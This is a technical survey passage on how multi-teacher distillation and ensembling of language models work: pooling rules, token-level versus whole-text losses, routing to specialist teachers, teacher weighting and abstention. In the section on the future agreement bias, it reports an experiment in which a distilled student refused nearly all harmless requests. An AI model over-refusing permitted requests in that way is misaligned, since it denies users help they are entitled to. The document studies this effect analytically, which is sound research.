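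*Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling from a fixed-weight token-level average as equivalent to picking a teacher at random for every token and letting it write that token, so a single text can splice together several teachers' writing. To sample from the whole-text average, one teacher is picked at random and writes the entire text.

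The changing weights also have a Bayesian meaning. If someone picks a teacher at random and hides the choice, wₖ(c) is the probability that teacher k wrote the text so far, c. This is Raiffa's rule for updating a linear pool, with c as the evidence. *Beyond Word N-Grams*, a language modelling paper from the 1990s, already weights each model in a mixture by its posterior probability given the words seen so far.

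The weights in the whole-text linear pool can change quickly. If teacher 1 gives every token twice the probability that teacher 2 does, equal starting weights become about 1,000 to 1 after ten tokens. The pool then relies almost entirely on teacher 1, while the fixed-weight version keeps switching between the two teachers.

### The logarithmic pool has to look ahead

For the logarithmic pool, the weights stay fixed but the rescaling changes. Let g(x | c) be the weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities for the next token. Di and colleagues show that the whole-text pool gives that token the probability

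t(x | c) = g(x | c) × V(c, x) / V(c).

V(c) adds up the geometric means of all the ways to finish the text after c, and V(c, x) does the same after c and x. V is 1 for a finished text, and working backwards from there gives

V(c) = Σₓ g(x | c) V(c, x).

Like the constant Z for a single prediction, V is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the teachers agree on everything that can follow. In the running example, V is 0.22 after "It" and 1 after "I". As the first word, "It" scores 0.81 × 0.22 = 0.18 and "I" scores 0.19, which is why "I" ends up with 0.52.

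Token-level pooling leaves out V and divides g(x | c) by its own sum over tokens, Z(c). The two levels match only where V(c, x) is the same for every possible next token. That is unlikely in real text, because some words lead to more predictable continuations than others. *Information from coincidences* (Balsubramani, 2026) tracked this kind of constant through text for a language model given several prompts, and found that it rose and fell with clause structure.

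Looking ahead can raise the pool's probability of a wrong first token. Di and colleagues construct a case with two possible tokens, *a* and *b*, where *a* is the correct first token. An expert with a weight of 0.9 gives *a* a probability of 0.99 at the first position and, if the first token is *a*, at every later position. If the first token is *b*, the expert gives each token 0.5 from then on. A second teacher, with a weight of 0.1, always gives each token 0.5. The teachers agree exactly after an initial *b*, so V is 1 there, but after an initial *a*, V shrinks by about 6% for every further token.

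When the text is one token long, whole-text pooling gives *a* a probability of 0.98. That probability falls to 0.85 at 40 tokens, and from 68 tokens onward *b* is more probable, although the expert's preference for *a* never changes. Each text that starts with *b* is still improbable, but there are so many that their combined probability exceeds that of the correct text. Di and colleagues prove that this reversal can occur however small the uninformed teacher's weight is, if the text is long enough. Token-level pooling gives *a* a probability of 0.98 at every length.

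### Which of these pools does training produce?

Developers rarely compute these targets directly. The loss and the texts used to compare the student with the teachers determine which pool the student learns. The table assumes the student can match its target.

| Training method | Target |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on texts that the teachers wrote | Whole-text linear pool |
| Forward KL to every teacher at each token, fixed weights | Token-level linear pool |
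| Reverse KL over whole texts | Whole-text logarithmic pool |
| Reverse KL to every teacher at each token, ignoring later tokens | Token-level logarithmic pool |

The method in the first row applies the changing weights automatically. If the teachers write training texts in proportion to their weights, a teacher that often produces the opening c supplies more of the examples that begin with c. As Di and colleagues show, the next tokens in those examples then follow the exact rule. The developer doesn't need to see any teacher probabilities, so the method is practical when a teacher is available only through a service that returns text. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) points out that token-level averaging isn't possible with such a service and generally gives a text a different probability than whole-text averaging does.

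Developers who have the probabilities can lose this advantage by accident. If every teacher scores every text with the same weight, even texts it would hardly ever have written, the student learns the spliced pool in the second row.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) uses the chain rule of probability to show that the whole-text forward KL equals the sum of the per-token forward KLs along texts the teacher wrote, while the whole-text reverse KL equals the sum of the per-token reverse KLs along texts the student wrote. The per-token and whole-text reverse losses can still produce different updates, even though their values are equal on the student's texts.

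The difference lies in the constant that didn't matter for a single prediction. Applying the reverse-KL identity at every position turns the weighted whole-text loss into

average over the student's texts of Σ [KL(q(· | c) || G(· | c)) − log Z(c)],

where the sum runs over the prefixes c of the text and G(· | c) is the token-level logarithmic pool. The student's choice of token at a given position doesn't affect −log Z(c) there, but its earlier tokens determine which prefixes it reaches. It can lower the total by writing openings after which the teachers agree.

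In the running example, −log Z is 1.51 nats after "It" and zero after "I". A student that matches the token-level pool starts with "It" 81% of the time and has an average loss of 1.223. Raising the probability of "I don't know" to 0.52 lowers the loss to 0.997, and a whole-text gradient pushes the student in that direction. The usual per-token update doesn't, because it treats the prefixes as fixed. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* calls the per-token update a biased substitute for the whole-text gradient because it leaves out the future log-ratios. "Biased" here means only that the update follows a different objective, which may be the better one.

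Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, studied the same difference with one teacher, where the relevant agreement is between the teacher and the student. They prove that the whole-text reverse KL has the same gradient as a per-token reverse KL toward an altered teacher, which gives token x a probability proportional to

p(x | c) × exp(−R(c, x)).

R(c, x) is the reverse KL between student and teacher over everything that follows the token x. A token can therefore gain probability just because the student already continues it much as the teacher would, even if the teacher rarely chooses that token. This effect is called the future agreement bias.

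With one teacher, R falls to zero when the student matches the teacher everywhere, so the bias is temporary. With several teachers, R is a weighted sum of divergences, which can't reach zero where the teachers disagree. Its minimum is −log V(c, x), and substituting that into the exponential gives the factor V(c, x) in the exact rule for the logarithmic pool, so the preference for agreement is part of the final target.

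Even the temporary version can do lasting damage. Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher from the same model family. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. With the whole-text loss, the student refused nearly all of the harmless requests. With per-token losses, its refusal rates on both kinds of request moved toward the teacher's. The result was similar with a pair of models from another family. Refusals are short and formulaic, so they leave little room for disagreement, while a helpful answer can continue in many ways.

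This experiment had only one teacher, so it is only indirect evidence about pools. But teachers that refuse in similar words and answer in different words would create the same pressure, and it would persist as the student learned.

Training with the whole-text loss can also be slow. Strauss and colleagues prove this for a task where the student must choose the correct branch at each level of a binary tree. The number of updates grows at least exponentially with the square of the depth, while for per-token losses it grows only slightly faster than the depth. With the whole-text loss, the student first learns to take the wrong branch at the root, because the teacher chooses at random after that branch, as the untrained student does. The bias can also help when a problem has several solutions and the student already carries out one of them as the teacher would. The whole-text loss can then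 quickly raise the probability that the student starts that solution.

### Pooling whole texts when generating answers

A developer may want to favor openings on which the teachers will agree. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find names of people who are both physicists and authors. They generated 200 completions by multiplying the next-token probabilities under the two prompts, then scored each completion in two ways. The token-level score came from this step-by-step product, and the whole-text score multiplied the whole completion's probabilities under the two prompts.

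They compared both scores with the probability of each completion after an explicit joint prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-text scores had a correlation of 0.958 with this probability, while the token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is not significantly different from zero. "A great guy" got too high a token-level score because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt, though the full phrase is an unlikely answer. "Carl Sagan" got too low a score. This is only one pair of prompts and one old model, but the errors arise through the mechanism that the factor V describes, because the token-level product leaves out what is likely to follow each word.

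Chan and colleagues used *sequential Monte Carlo* to sample from whole-text pools. The method extends several partial texts at once and weights each one to correct for the difference between the sampler's token proposals and the pool. It periodically replaces low-weight texts with copies of higher-weight ones. With enough partial texts, the samples approach the exact pool. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, pooled over two equally weighted prompts and sampled with ten partial texts. Accuracy is the percentage of probability on correct answers.

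| Task | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Logarithmic pool | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Database queries | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| Structured documents | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| School mathematics | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Multiple choice | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

The average does poorly because its expected accuracy can't exceed the best teacher's, as is also true for a single prediction. Its accuracy of 39.3 on database queries is above this limit, probably because ten partial texts only approximate the pooled distribution.

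The minimum and the logarithmic pool put more probability on answers that are plausible under both prompts. Chan and colleagues found that this helps most when both prompts sometimes succeed on the same question. It helps less when one prompt succeeds and the other fails, because the two distributions then have little agreement to use.

The better rule also varied by task and model. On school mathematics, the logarithmic pool beat the minimum for two of the three models. With Phi-4, it reached 33.1%, compared with 28.4% for the minimum, 15.4% for the better prompt and 3.9% for the average. With Qwen 2.5, one prompt alone scored 84.8%, while the best pool scored 79.1%. On multiple-choice questions, the better prompt beat every pool for all three models. If a developer knows that one teacher is much better on a task, using it alone may work better than pooling.

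Much of the advantage comes from choosing a rule that favours agreement, and whole-text sampling adds to it. On word sorting with Phi-4, the minimum scored 26.6% at the token level and 29.0% over whole texts, and the logarithmic pool scored 26.2% and 28.5%. These figures are uncertain enough that the differences could be partly chance. Whole-text sampling with ten partial texts took about twice as long as token-level pooling and about 15 times as long as running one model.

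These experiments generated answers without training a student. The limit on averaging also applies to students, but the gains from the minimum and the logarithmic pool may not. A student trained with a per-token loss learns the token-level pool, so it wouldn't benefit from looking ahead. A developer could instead generate texts from a whole-text pool and train the student on them with cross-entropy, which would make that pool the target. Even then, students often fail to match their targets, so the pool's accuracy is only a guide to the student's.

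### Can token-level averaging beat the best teacher?

The limit on averaging applies to whole texts, and token-level averaging can get around it by splicing together steps from different teachers. Suppose an answer needs two steps. Teacher 1 gets the first right 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time, and teacher 2 has the opposite strengths. Each teacher gets both steps right 45% of the time, and so does their whole-text average. The token-level average gets each step right 70% of the time, so it gets both right 49% of the time.

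Fu and colleagues report gains of this kind. Two Qwen models scored 79.8% and 79.4% on school mathematics, and their token-level average scored 83.1%. Two other models scored 73.4% and 73.0% on science questions, and 78.8% when combined. But on two tests of general knowledge and science, where one of the Qwen models was far weaker than the other, the average scored slightly below the better model.

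Fu and colleagues' setup favours the ensemble in some respects. They tried weights in steps of 0.1 and reported the best result. They also averaged only over the models' five or ten most probable tokens, and removing improbable tokens can itself make sampled answers more accurate. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, found that token-level averaging methods usually fell below the mean accuracy of the two models. They attribute this to the theoretical limit, although it strictly covers only whole-text averages. They also acknowledge that their models differed a lot in accuracy, which is known to weaken such methods.

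The experiments suggest that token-level averaging can help when the teachers are about equally good and have different strengths, but can hurt when they are unequal in quality. It is therefore a reasonable training target for a student only if the developer has checked that the teachers' continuations are compatible.

Fu and colleagues also used their account of averaging to save computation. Because only one randomly chosen model has to write each token, generation was 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as when computing the full average, with nearly the same accuracy. The shortcut fails if the developer always takes the most probable token instead of sampling, since that token depends on all the models.

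### When teachers divide words differently

Token-level pooling assumes that all the teachers use the same tokens, but models from different developers divide text differently. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name "Sofia", which one model may write as "So" followed by "fia" while another uses a single token. If the pool selects "So", the second model must continue from a fragment it will rarely have seen in this position, and its next prediction may be nonsense.

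Such errors accumulate in long answers. Yun and colleagues combined two models that scored 74.8% and 72.4% on competition math when they wrote out their reasoning. Averaging at every token reduced the score to 59.6%. On general-knowledge questions that needed only a short, direct answer, the same method did slightly better than either model.

Their remedy is to average only at positions where all the models have reached the end of one of their own tokens and don't already agree sufficiently on what comes next. The pair then scored 77.4% on competition mathematics, although the method averaged at fewer than 4% of the tokens. The method also sharpened the average when every token had a probability below one half. Using a geometric mean instead of the average at those positions raised the mean score over three tests slightly, from 82.4% to 82.7%.

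Averaging at every token can also reduce accuracy when the models' tokens mostly match. When Yun and colleagues combined two models that divide more than 99% of common English words identically, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 85.9% for the better model to 80.0%, although accuracy on competition mathematics rose.

Chan and colleagues avoid the mismatch by converting every model into a distribution over bytes, the units in which computers store text. The probability of a string of bytes is the total probability of all the token sequences that spell it. The teachers then assign probabilities to the same set of outcomes, but the method is slow. It took 76 to 155 seconds per answer, compared with about 5 seconds for models that shared a vocabulary. A developer who wants the whole-text linear pool can get it with much less computation by having the teachers write complete texts in their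 own tokens, then dividing those texts into the student's tokens and training the student on them.

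## Is it better to pool specialist teachers or to choose among them?

Specialists trained from one starting model share its vocabulary, so a developer can pool their distributions token by token. But a mathematics specialist is a better guide to a mathematics problem than a coding specialist is, and a developer who knows each prompt's subject can route it to the matching specialist. Several experiments from 2026 found that routing worked better than pooling with equal weights. Pooling with weights that change from token to token did about as well as routing, and sometimes better.

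### How specialists become one student

Laboratories train specialists separately because each skill suits a different kind of reinforcement learning. A mathematics model can earn rewards for correct final answers, while a software model has to run its code in a sandbox. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the routed method that the Chinese company Xiaomi used for its model MiMo-V2-Flash. They first fine-tune a base model on broad data, then train one copy of it per domain with reinforcement learning. The student starts from the same fine-tuned model and repeats four steps:

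1. The student writes a response to a prompt from a mixture of all the domains.
2. The prompt's domain label selects one teacher.
3. That teacher reads the response and computes its own probability for each token.
4. An update reduces the reverse KL between the student and that teacher at every token.

In the simplest version, the reward for each token is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student writes a token that it gave a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.6, the reward is 0.69, and the student becomes more likely to write that token again. Ordinary reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for the whole response, so the student gets much less information from each attempt.

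Ma and colleagues compared routed distillation with other ways of combining skills in a 30-billion-parameter model. They used a scale on which 0 is the level of the starting student and 1 is the level of the specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. Routed distillation scored 0.94. Joint reinforcement learning on all three domains scored 0.88, and the better of two ways of merging the specialists' parameters scored 0.86. Fine-tuning on texts the specialists had written scored 0.82, and training on one domain after another scored 0.78.

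The method also has organisational advantages. Teams can develop specialists in parallel, and a failed training run affects only one of them.

### What DeepSeek-V4's weights imply

The training loss in *DeepSeek-V4* is a weighted sum of reverse KLs, one per specialist. It amounts to a logarithmic pool if several specialists have positive weights and to routing if only one does. The report doesn't make clear which method DeepSeek used, because it lists no values for the weights and says only that a weight is "typically determined by the relative importance of the expert".

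Two details suggest routing. The report says the student learns from the expert relevant to the task, such as the mathematics expert on mathematics problems. Fixed positive weights would also pull the student toward the coding and writing experts on every mathematics problem. DeepSeek's system also sorts training samples by teacher, so it loads each teacher's output layer only once per batch. This fits with using one teacher per sample, though it doesn't rule out using several. *MOPD-Router* (2026), which lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with several teachers, describes one teacher per prompt as the usual practice.

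Routing also takes less computation, since only one teacher has to read each response. With more than ten teachers, a pool would need more than ten times as much teacher computation. DeepSeek already uses extra computation to calculate the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because rewards based only on the tokens that the student wrote gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable.

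### Equal weights dilute a specialist

A short calculation shows what equal pooling does to specialists with a common origin. Suppose the starting model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 and the mathematics specialist has learned to give it 0.9. Two other specialists had no reason to change and still give it 0.5. With p₀ for the starting model and p₁ for the mathematics specialist, the equally weighted logarithmic pool is

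t(x) = p₁(x)^(1/3) × p₀(x)^(2/3) / Z.

The specialist raised the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, but the pool raises them only to the cube root of 9, about 2.1:1, or a probability of 0.68. The other teachers learned nothing relevant, so their odds stay at 1:1 and pull the average down.

Experiments show a loss of this kind. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) released a 3-billion-parameter starting model and three specialists trained from it, in mathematics, code and instruction following. Sun and colleagues used these models to compare ways of weighting the teachers, with five training seeds for each. They used two training sets of 7,458 prompts, one in which every prompt required a single skill and another in which most prompts combined two, such as a mathematics problem with formatting rules.

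The starting student averaged 24.89 points across the three domains. Using the right specialist for each test would raise the average to 30.52, and the table shows how much of that gap each student closed.

| Teacher weights | Single-skill prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Routing by label | 94.0% | not tested |
| Weights set at each token | 91.5% | 98.0% |
| Equal | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Random at each token | 50.3% | 54.5% |
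| Code teacher only | 51.5% | 50.8% |

Pooling three teachers equally did hardly better than copying the code teacher for everything. The random weights are a second test of equal pooling, because the loss is linear in the weights and each teacher's random weight averages one third. The differences between the equal-weight and random-weight rows therefore give an idea of the noise.

Routing beat the token-level weights by 0.14 points on single-skill prompts, which is less than the standard deviation across seeds. Sun and colleagues left routing out of the mixed-prompt comparison because no single label fits a mixed prompt. A developer could still assign each mixed prompt to its most relevant teacher, so the 98.0% result shows a large advantage over equal pooling but not over every form of routing. The tests measured the three skills separately, so they don't show which student is best at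 questions that need two skills at once.

### Weights that change at every token

Sun and colleagues' method, TrustMOPD, infers a teacher's relevance from how far its specialist training has moved it from the starting model at the current point in the text. For each possible next token x, it computes

d(x) = log [p(x) / p₀(x)],

where p is the teacher's distribution, and subtracts the average of d over the vocabulary. The square root of the sum of squares of the results gives the size of the teacher's change. Some training runs change a model more than others, so the method divides this size by the teacher's average on a sample of the student's responses. Without that correction the code teacher would look more relevant to mathematics than the mathematics teacher, with an average change of 6.33 against 4.08.

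Each teacher's weight is proportional to its corrected score raised to the seventh power, so a teacher with a score of 1.2 gets about 3.6 times the weight of one with a score of 1.0. The target is still a logarithmic pool, but it is often close to routing. On single-skill prompts, the matching teacher received an average weight of 0.69 for mathematics, 0.65 for code and 0.99 for instruction following. In the example above, a weight of 0.69 on the mathematics specialist gives the correct token a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.68 under equal weights.

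Changing weights within a response helped mainly on mixed prompts. Giving each teacher its average weight for the whole response lowered performance by 0.92 points on those prompts and by only 0.05 on single-skill prompts. The 98.0% depends partly on choosing the power well, since the share of the gap closed on mixed prompts was 79% with a power of 3 and 87% with a power of 9.

One weakness of this score is that it counts every token in the vocabulary equally. A teacher that changed the odds among thousands of very unlikely tokens can look relevant even if its likely answers haven't changed.

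The main method in *MOPD-Router*, ExpertAlign, uses only the student's 16 most probable tokens. For each teacher, it compares two directions in log-probability. One runs from the teachers' shared base model to the teacher and represents what that teacher learned. The other runs from the student to the teacher and represents what the teacher would teach now. The teacher's weight is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if the cosine is negative. If the student starts as the base model, the two directions are identical at first, so all the teachers that differ from the base model get equal weights, which then separate as the student learns.

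The table gives average scores over nine tests for students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The three teachers, tested on their own domains, averaged 52.13. In the unlabelled set, another language model supplied the labels for the two routed methods.

| Teacher weights | Labelled, 1.7B | Labelled, 4B | Unlabelled, 1.7B | Unlabelled, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35.78 | 48.16 | 34.49 | 47.88 |
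| By confidence | 37.53 | 50.46 | 34.65 | 48.06 |
| Routing by label | 37.52 | 50.63 | 36.33 | 48.76 |
| Routing, balanced across domains | 39.08 | 52.37 | 34.02 | 49.41 |
| ExpertAlign | 40.19 | 54.58 | 38.58 | 53.76 |

The method in the "equal" row averages the teachers' log-probabilities for each token the student wrote, so it is also a logarithmic pool. It did worse than ordinary routing in all four columns, even when the labels came from a model.

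Teachers that don't match the label can still contribute something. When ExpertAlign could use only the matching teacher, the labelled scores fell by 2.40 points for the smaller student and 2.75 for the larger one. A solution to a mathematics problem may include a Python check or a required output format, and the code or instruction-following teacher has more to teach about those parts. The poor results of equal pooling are therefore evidence only that the teachers shouldn't have the same weight everywhere.

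### Why confidence is a poor weight

An alternative is to trust the most certain teacher, the one whose next-token distribution has the lowest entropy. In the table, this helped on labelled prompts but scored less than 0.2 points above equal pooling on unlabelled ones. The mathematics teacher consistently had much lower entropy than the others, so it received extra weight whatever the student was writing. Correcting for each teacher's usual entropy improved the results only slightly.

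A teacher's confidence is also different from its usefulness. It may give the next token a high probability only because any model would, as in the middle of a common phrase. Where a solution could proceed in several ways, an expert teacher may rightly spread its probability over several tokens, and how it weights them can be worth learning.

Sun and colleagues reached a similar result. They replaced their measure of change with the teacher's entropy, the probability the teacher gave to the student's token, or the teacher's divergence from the student. These versions scored 1.63 to 2.08 points below the full method on single-skill prompts and 1.48 to 3.06 points below it on mixed ones. Equal weights scored 2.09 and 2.76 points below it, respectively, so the alternatives were at best a modest improvement over equal weights.

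### How often do the teachers conflict?

Routing gives each prompt a consistent target, but training on every prompt still updates the same student. Training toward the code teacher on one prompt could undo what the student learned from the mathematics teacher on another. The 2026 papers reach different conclusions about how serious this problem is.

Gao and colleagues found little conflict among their three specialist teachers. They had each teacher compute the log-probability of every token that the student wrote, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest values for each token. The average gap was 0.126 nats. Only 0.62% of tokens had a gap above 1 nat, which means that one teacher gave the token at least 2.7 times the probability that another did.

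They then tried to remove the conflict. Leaving out the 1% of tokens with the largest gaps lowered the final score by 0.52 points, and leaving out 20% lowered it by 0.75. They also tested a consensus target that averaged the teachers' log-probabilities, except at tokens with a gap above 1 nat, where it kept the routed teacher. This target is an equally weighted logarithmic pool at more than 99% of tokens. It scored 0.83 points below routing, which lost about a third of the 2.38 points that routing had added to the starting student's score.

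Gao and colleagues blame a different problem for the student's weak results. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the training prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens, because their responses averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 in the other domains. The training loss counted every token equally, so the student learned little about following instructions. They raised the share of the gap closed from 35.6% to 83.4% by balancing the domains, training more on those where the student was furthest from its teacher, and keeping the rewards up to date.

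This may explain why routing did so much better in Sun and colleagues' experiment with the same specialists. In their single-skill set, 54% of the prompts tested instruction following, and their stated loss averages within each response first, so short responses count as much as long ones. The gap between two routed students can be larger than the gap between routing and pooling, so comparing pooling rules across papers is risky.

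Lin and colleagues seem to find the opposite. Their consensus method gives a token a reward of +1 if every teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and −1 if every teacher assigns it a lower one. When some teachers' probabilities are higher than the student's and others' are lower, the method follows the routed teacher unless another teacher's probability differs strongly from the student's in the opposite direction. In a version where any difference in the opposite direction counted, more than 90% of tokens eventually received no reward.

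The two measurements are compatible. If two teachers give a token 0.50 and 0.52 and the student gives it 0.51, the teachers disagree about the direction of the update, but the gap is only 0.04 nats. Such cases become more common as the student approaches its teachers, which fits the steady rise Lin and colleagues observed during training. Most of this disagreement is too small to matter. When Lin and colleagues ignored objections below 0.8 nats, the student beat ordinary routing by about 1.2 points on average over six mathematics tests and 2.6 points over three coding tests, whereas without this threshold it only matched routing.

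Disagreement can matter even when it is rare. In a separate experiment with one teacher, Lin and colleagues successfully trained a student on fewer than 1.5% of its tokens, those to which the teacher assigned much higher probability than the student did. A specialist that has learned something new will often differ from the student and from the other specialists at the same tokens. That would explain why accuracy fell when Gao and colleagues removed the tokens with the most conflict, since those tokens may have contained much of what the student could learn from the specialists.

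Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* that conflict between domains harmed some students trained with routing. They trained 4-billion-parameter students on pairs of domains. Mathematics and code worked well together, but pairing medicine with mathematics lowered the student's medical accuracy from 41.0% to 39.5%, whereas training with the medical teacher alone raised it to 47.9%. Pairing medicine with code lowered it to 40.8%. In both medical pairs, the gradients from the two domains pointed in conflicting directions in a large share of the network's layers.

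Their remedy keeps the routed teacher and uses the other one as a check. At each token, it tests whether both teachers have moved in the same direction from a shared reference model. If so, it strengthens the routed teacher's correction by a factor λ above 1, and if they have moved in opposite directions, it uses a λ below 1. If λ were the same for every token, the target would be

t(x) = p₀(x)^(1−λ) × p(x)^λ / Z,

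where p₀ is the reference and p the routed teacher. With λ below 1, this is a logarithmic pool of the two, so disagreement keeps the student closer to the reference. The method also removes part of any parameter update that would move the student away from the other teacher on the same text. Medical accuracy rose to 48.2% alongside mathematics and 47.8% alongside code, and the other domain improved in both cases.

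### Where the teachers come from

The studies may disagree about conflict largely because their teachers had different origins. Gao and colleagues trained all their specialists from the student's starting model, and Lin and colleagues' specialists also began as the student model. Tian and colleagues used specialised 4-billion-parameter models as mathematics and code teachers, but their medical teacher came from a different, 8-billion-parameter base. Their experiment therefore changed the subject and the teacher's origin at the same time, so either could have caused the damage.

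Ma and colleagues varied only the teacher's origin, replacing their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger model from outside the pipeline. The student's score on one mathematics contest fell from 65.3% to 51.6%, below its starting level of 54.5%, and with another version of the loss it fell almost to zero. Its scores in the other two domains held up much better, so the problem looks more like a mismatch between the student and one teacher than a conflict between teachers. Such a mismatch can't fully explain Tian and colleagues' result, because their medical teacher worked well on its own.

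Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, try to remove the effect of a teacher's origin. They divide each teacher's distribution by that of its own base model, Bₖ, and apply the resulting changes to the student's starting distribution, A:

t(x) = A(x) × [p₁(x)/B₁(x)] × … × [pₙ(x)/Bₙ(x)] / Z.

If a teacher's base already preferred long answers, that preference appears in both pₖ and Bₖ and cancels out. When every teacher started from the student's own model, the formula becomes the product of the teachers divided by A^(n−1). This is the multiplicative pool from *Bayesian group belief*, corrected for a shared prior, which here is the starting model. Unlike equal logarithmic pooling, it doesn't dilute a specialist. In the earlier example, where only one of three teachers had learned to give the correct token 0.9, the target gives that token 0.9 instead of the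 0.68 from equal pooling.

Xu and colleagues compared this method with one that measured every teacher's change from A, even if the teacher was trained from a different model. The student had 1.5 billion parameters, and one teacher came from a larger base model. With two teachers, the methods scored about the same in mathematics, 29.1% and 29.0%. With three, subtracting each teacher's own base scored 33.5%, while subtracting A from every teacher scored 29.4%. When each prompt had only one teacher and the domains were mixed throughout training, the two methods' averages over five tests differed by just 0.6 points.

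The correction seems to matter most when several teachers contribute to the same token, because a large inherited difference in one teacher can outweigh the others. In the two-teacher pool, the outside teacher's contribution was 5.2 times as large as the other's before the correction, and the two differed by a factor of 1.44 afterwards. But the evidence is limited. Most of the three-teacher gain came from one 30-question contest, and the student remained far below its teachers, the weakest of which scored 46.6% in mathematics. The method also requires each teacher's exact base model, which developers don't always publish.

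### What pooling does to the student's confidence

All of these papers report their main results as task scores, such as the share of mathematics problems solved or tests passed. Those scores don't measure calibration or abstention, although the methods can produce students with very different levels of confidence. The table extends the earlier example, in which the starting model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5.

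| Three teachers' probabilities | Equal logarithmic pool | Routing to the first teacher | Adding up the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

In the second row, adding up the changes counts the same lesson three times. This is a real risk because specialists with a common origin may well have learned the same general habits. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't correct for differences in confidence between teachers either. The rescaling of teachers' scores that Sun and colleagues call "calibration" only makes the sizes of the changes comparable.

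Confidence may also explain part of the difference in task scores. Most of these tests sample the student's answers, so a student that gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 will score higher than one that gives it 0.68, even though both rank it first. Equal pooling may therefore have left some students ranking the correct token first but giving it too little probability. Retesting the equally pooled student at a lower sampling temperature would show how much of its lower score comes from this, and would take far less compute than training another student.

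## How does each rule treat abstention and a faulty teacher?

A student can abstain in three ways. "I don't know" can be an ordinary response with its own probability, as in the running example. The student can decline whenever its confidence in its best answer falls below a threshold, or the pooling rule can assign only the probability that the teachers share and treat the rest as abstention. A rule that encourages one kind of abstention can discourage another. The rules also differ in how much damage a single faulty teacher can do.

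### "I don't know" as a response

The logarithmic pool raised the probability of "I don't know" from 0.19 to 0.52 in the running example, but it doesn't always make students more cautious, because it favours responses that no teacher considers very unlikely, and abstention may not be one of them.

Suppose the possible responses are Yes, No and "I don't know". Teacher 1 mostly abstains, with probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) in that order. Teacher 2 favors Yes, with probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). The last column shows the probability that the student says Yes, given that it answers Yes or No.

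| Rule | Yes | No | "I don't know" | Yes, if answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.475 | 0.07 | 0.455 | 0.87 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Pointwise minimum | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Here the logarithmic pool gives abstention much less probability than the linear pool, because teacher 2 nearly rules it out. If teacher 2 gave "I don't know" 0.0001 instead of 0.01 and moved the difference to Yes, the linear pool would still give it 0.45, but the logarithmic pool would give it only 0.03. Under the logarithmic pool, one teacher that never abstains can remove most of the target's probability of abstaining. Such teachers seem to be common. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical question answering, cites a 2025 finding that frontier models almost never abstain when they should, and that training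 for reasoning makes this worse.

The pointwise minimum does worst. It answers 91% of the time and splits its answers evenly between Yes and No, although teacher 2 strongly favours Yes.

The linear pool keeps the abstention, which isn't always desirable. Teacher 1's "I don't know" may mean that nobody could answer the question, or only that teacher 1 lacks knowledge teacher 2 has. In the second case, a student that declines 45% of the time wastes what teacher 2 knows. The probabilities alone don't show which case applies.

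*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) used a weak and a strong teacher to train students to answer questions from a given text and to abstain if the text didn't support an answer. Its method reached correct abstention rates of 71.6% and 73.0% with two model families, about two points above the best alternative. One alternative merged the teachers' information into a single proxy teacher. At the first position of the response, the proxy gave an invalid token an average probability of 71%, compared with 1.25% under the strong teacher. A developer should therefore inspect the first few tokens of a combined target, where a response often commits to answering or declining.

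A single teacher can teach abstention. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), the teacher is a prompted copy of the student, and each student trained on one unanswerable problem. Students trained on either of the two problems where teacher and student initially disagreed most averaged 83.2% test accuracy. Those trained on either of the two with the least disagreement averaged 67.5%, no better than before training.

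### A threshold on confidence

As in the simulated review decisions, the costs of mistakes determine the threshold. If a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and declining costs c, a student whose best answer is correct with probability p should decline when the expected cost of answering, 1 − p, is greater than c, which means when

p < 1 − c.

If the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the student should answer when its probability p of being correct is above 0.9. If a correct answer adds g to the score, a wrong one subtracts l and declining leaves it unchanged, the student should answer when p is above l / (g + l). With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 4, the threshold is 0.8.

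The expected loss is linear in the probability of declining, so on any one input the best policy is either always to decline or always to answer. A student that samples "I don't know" 45% of the time can't do better than the better of those two.

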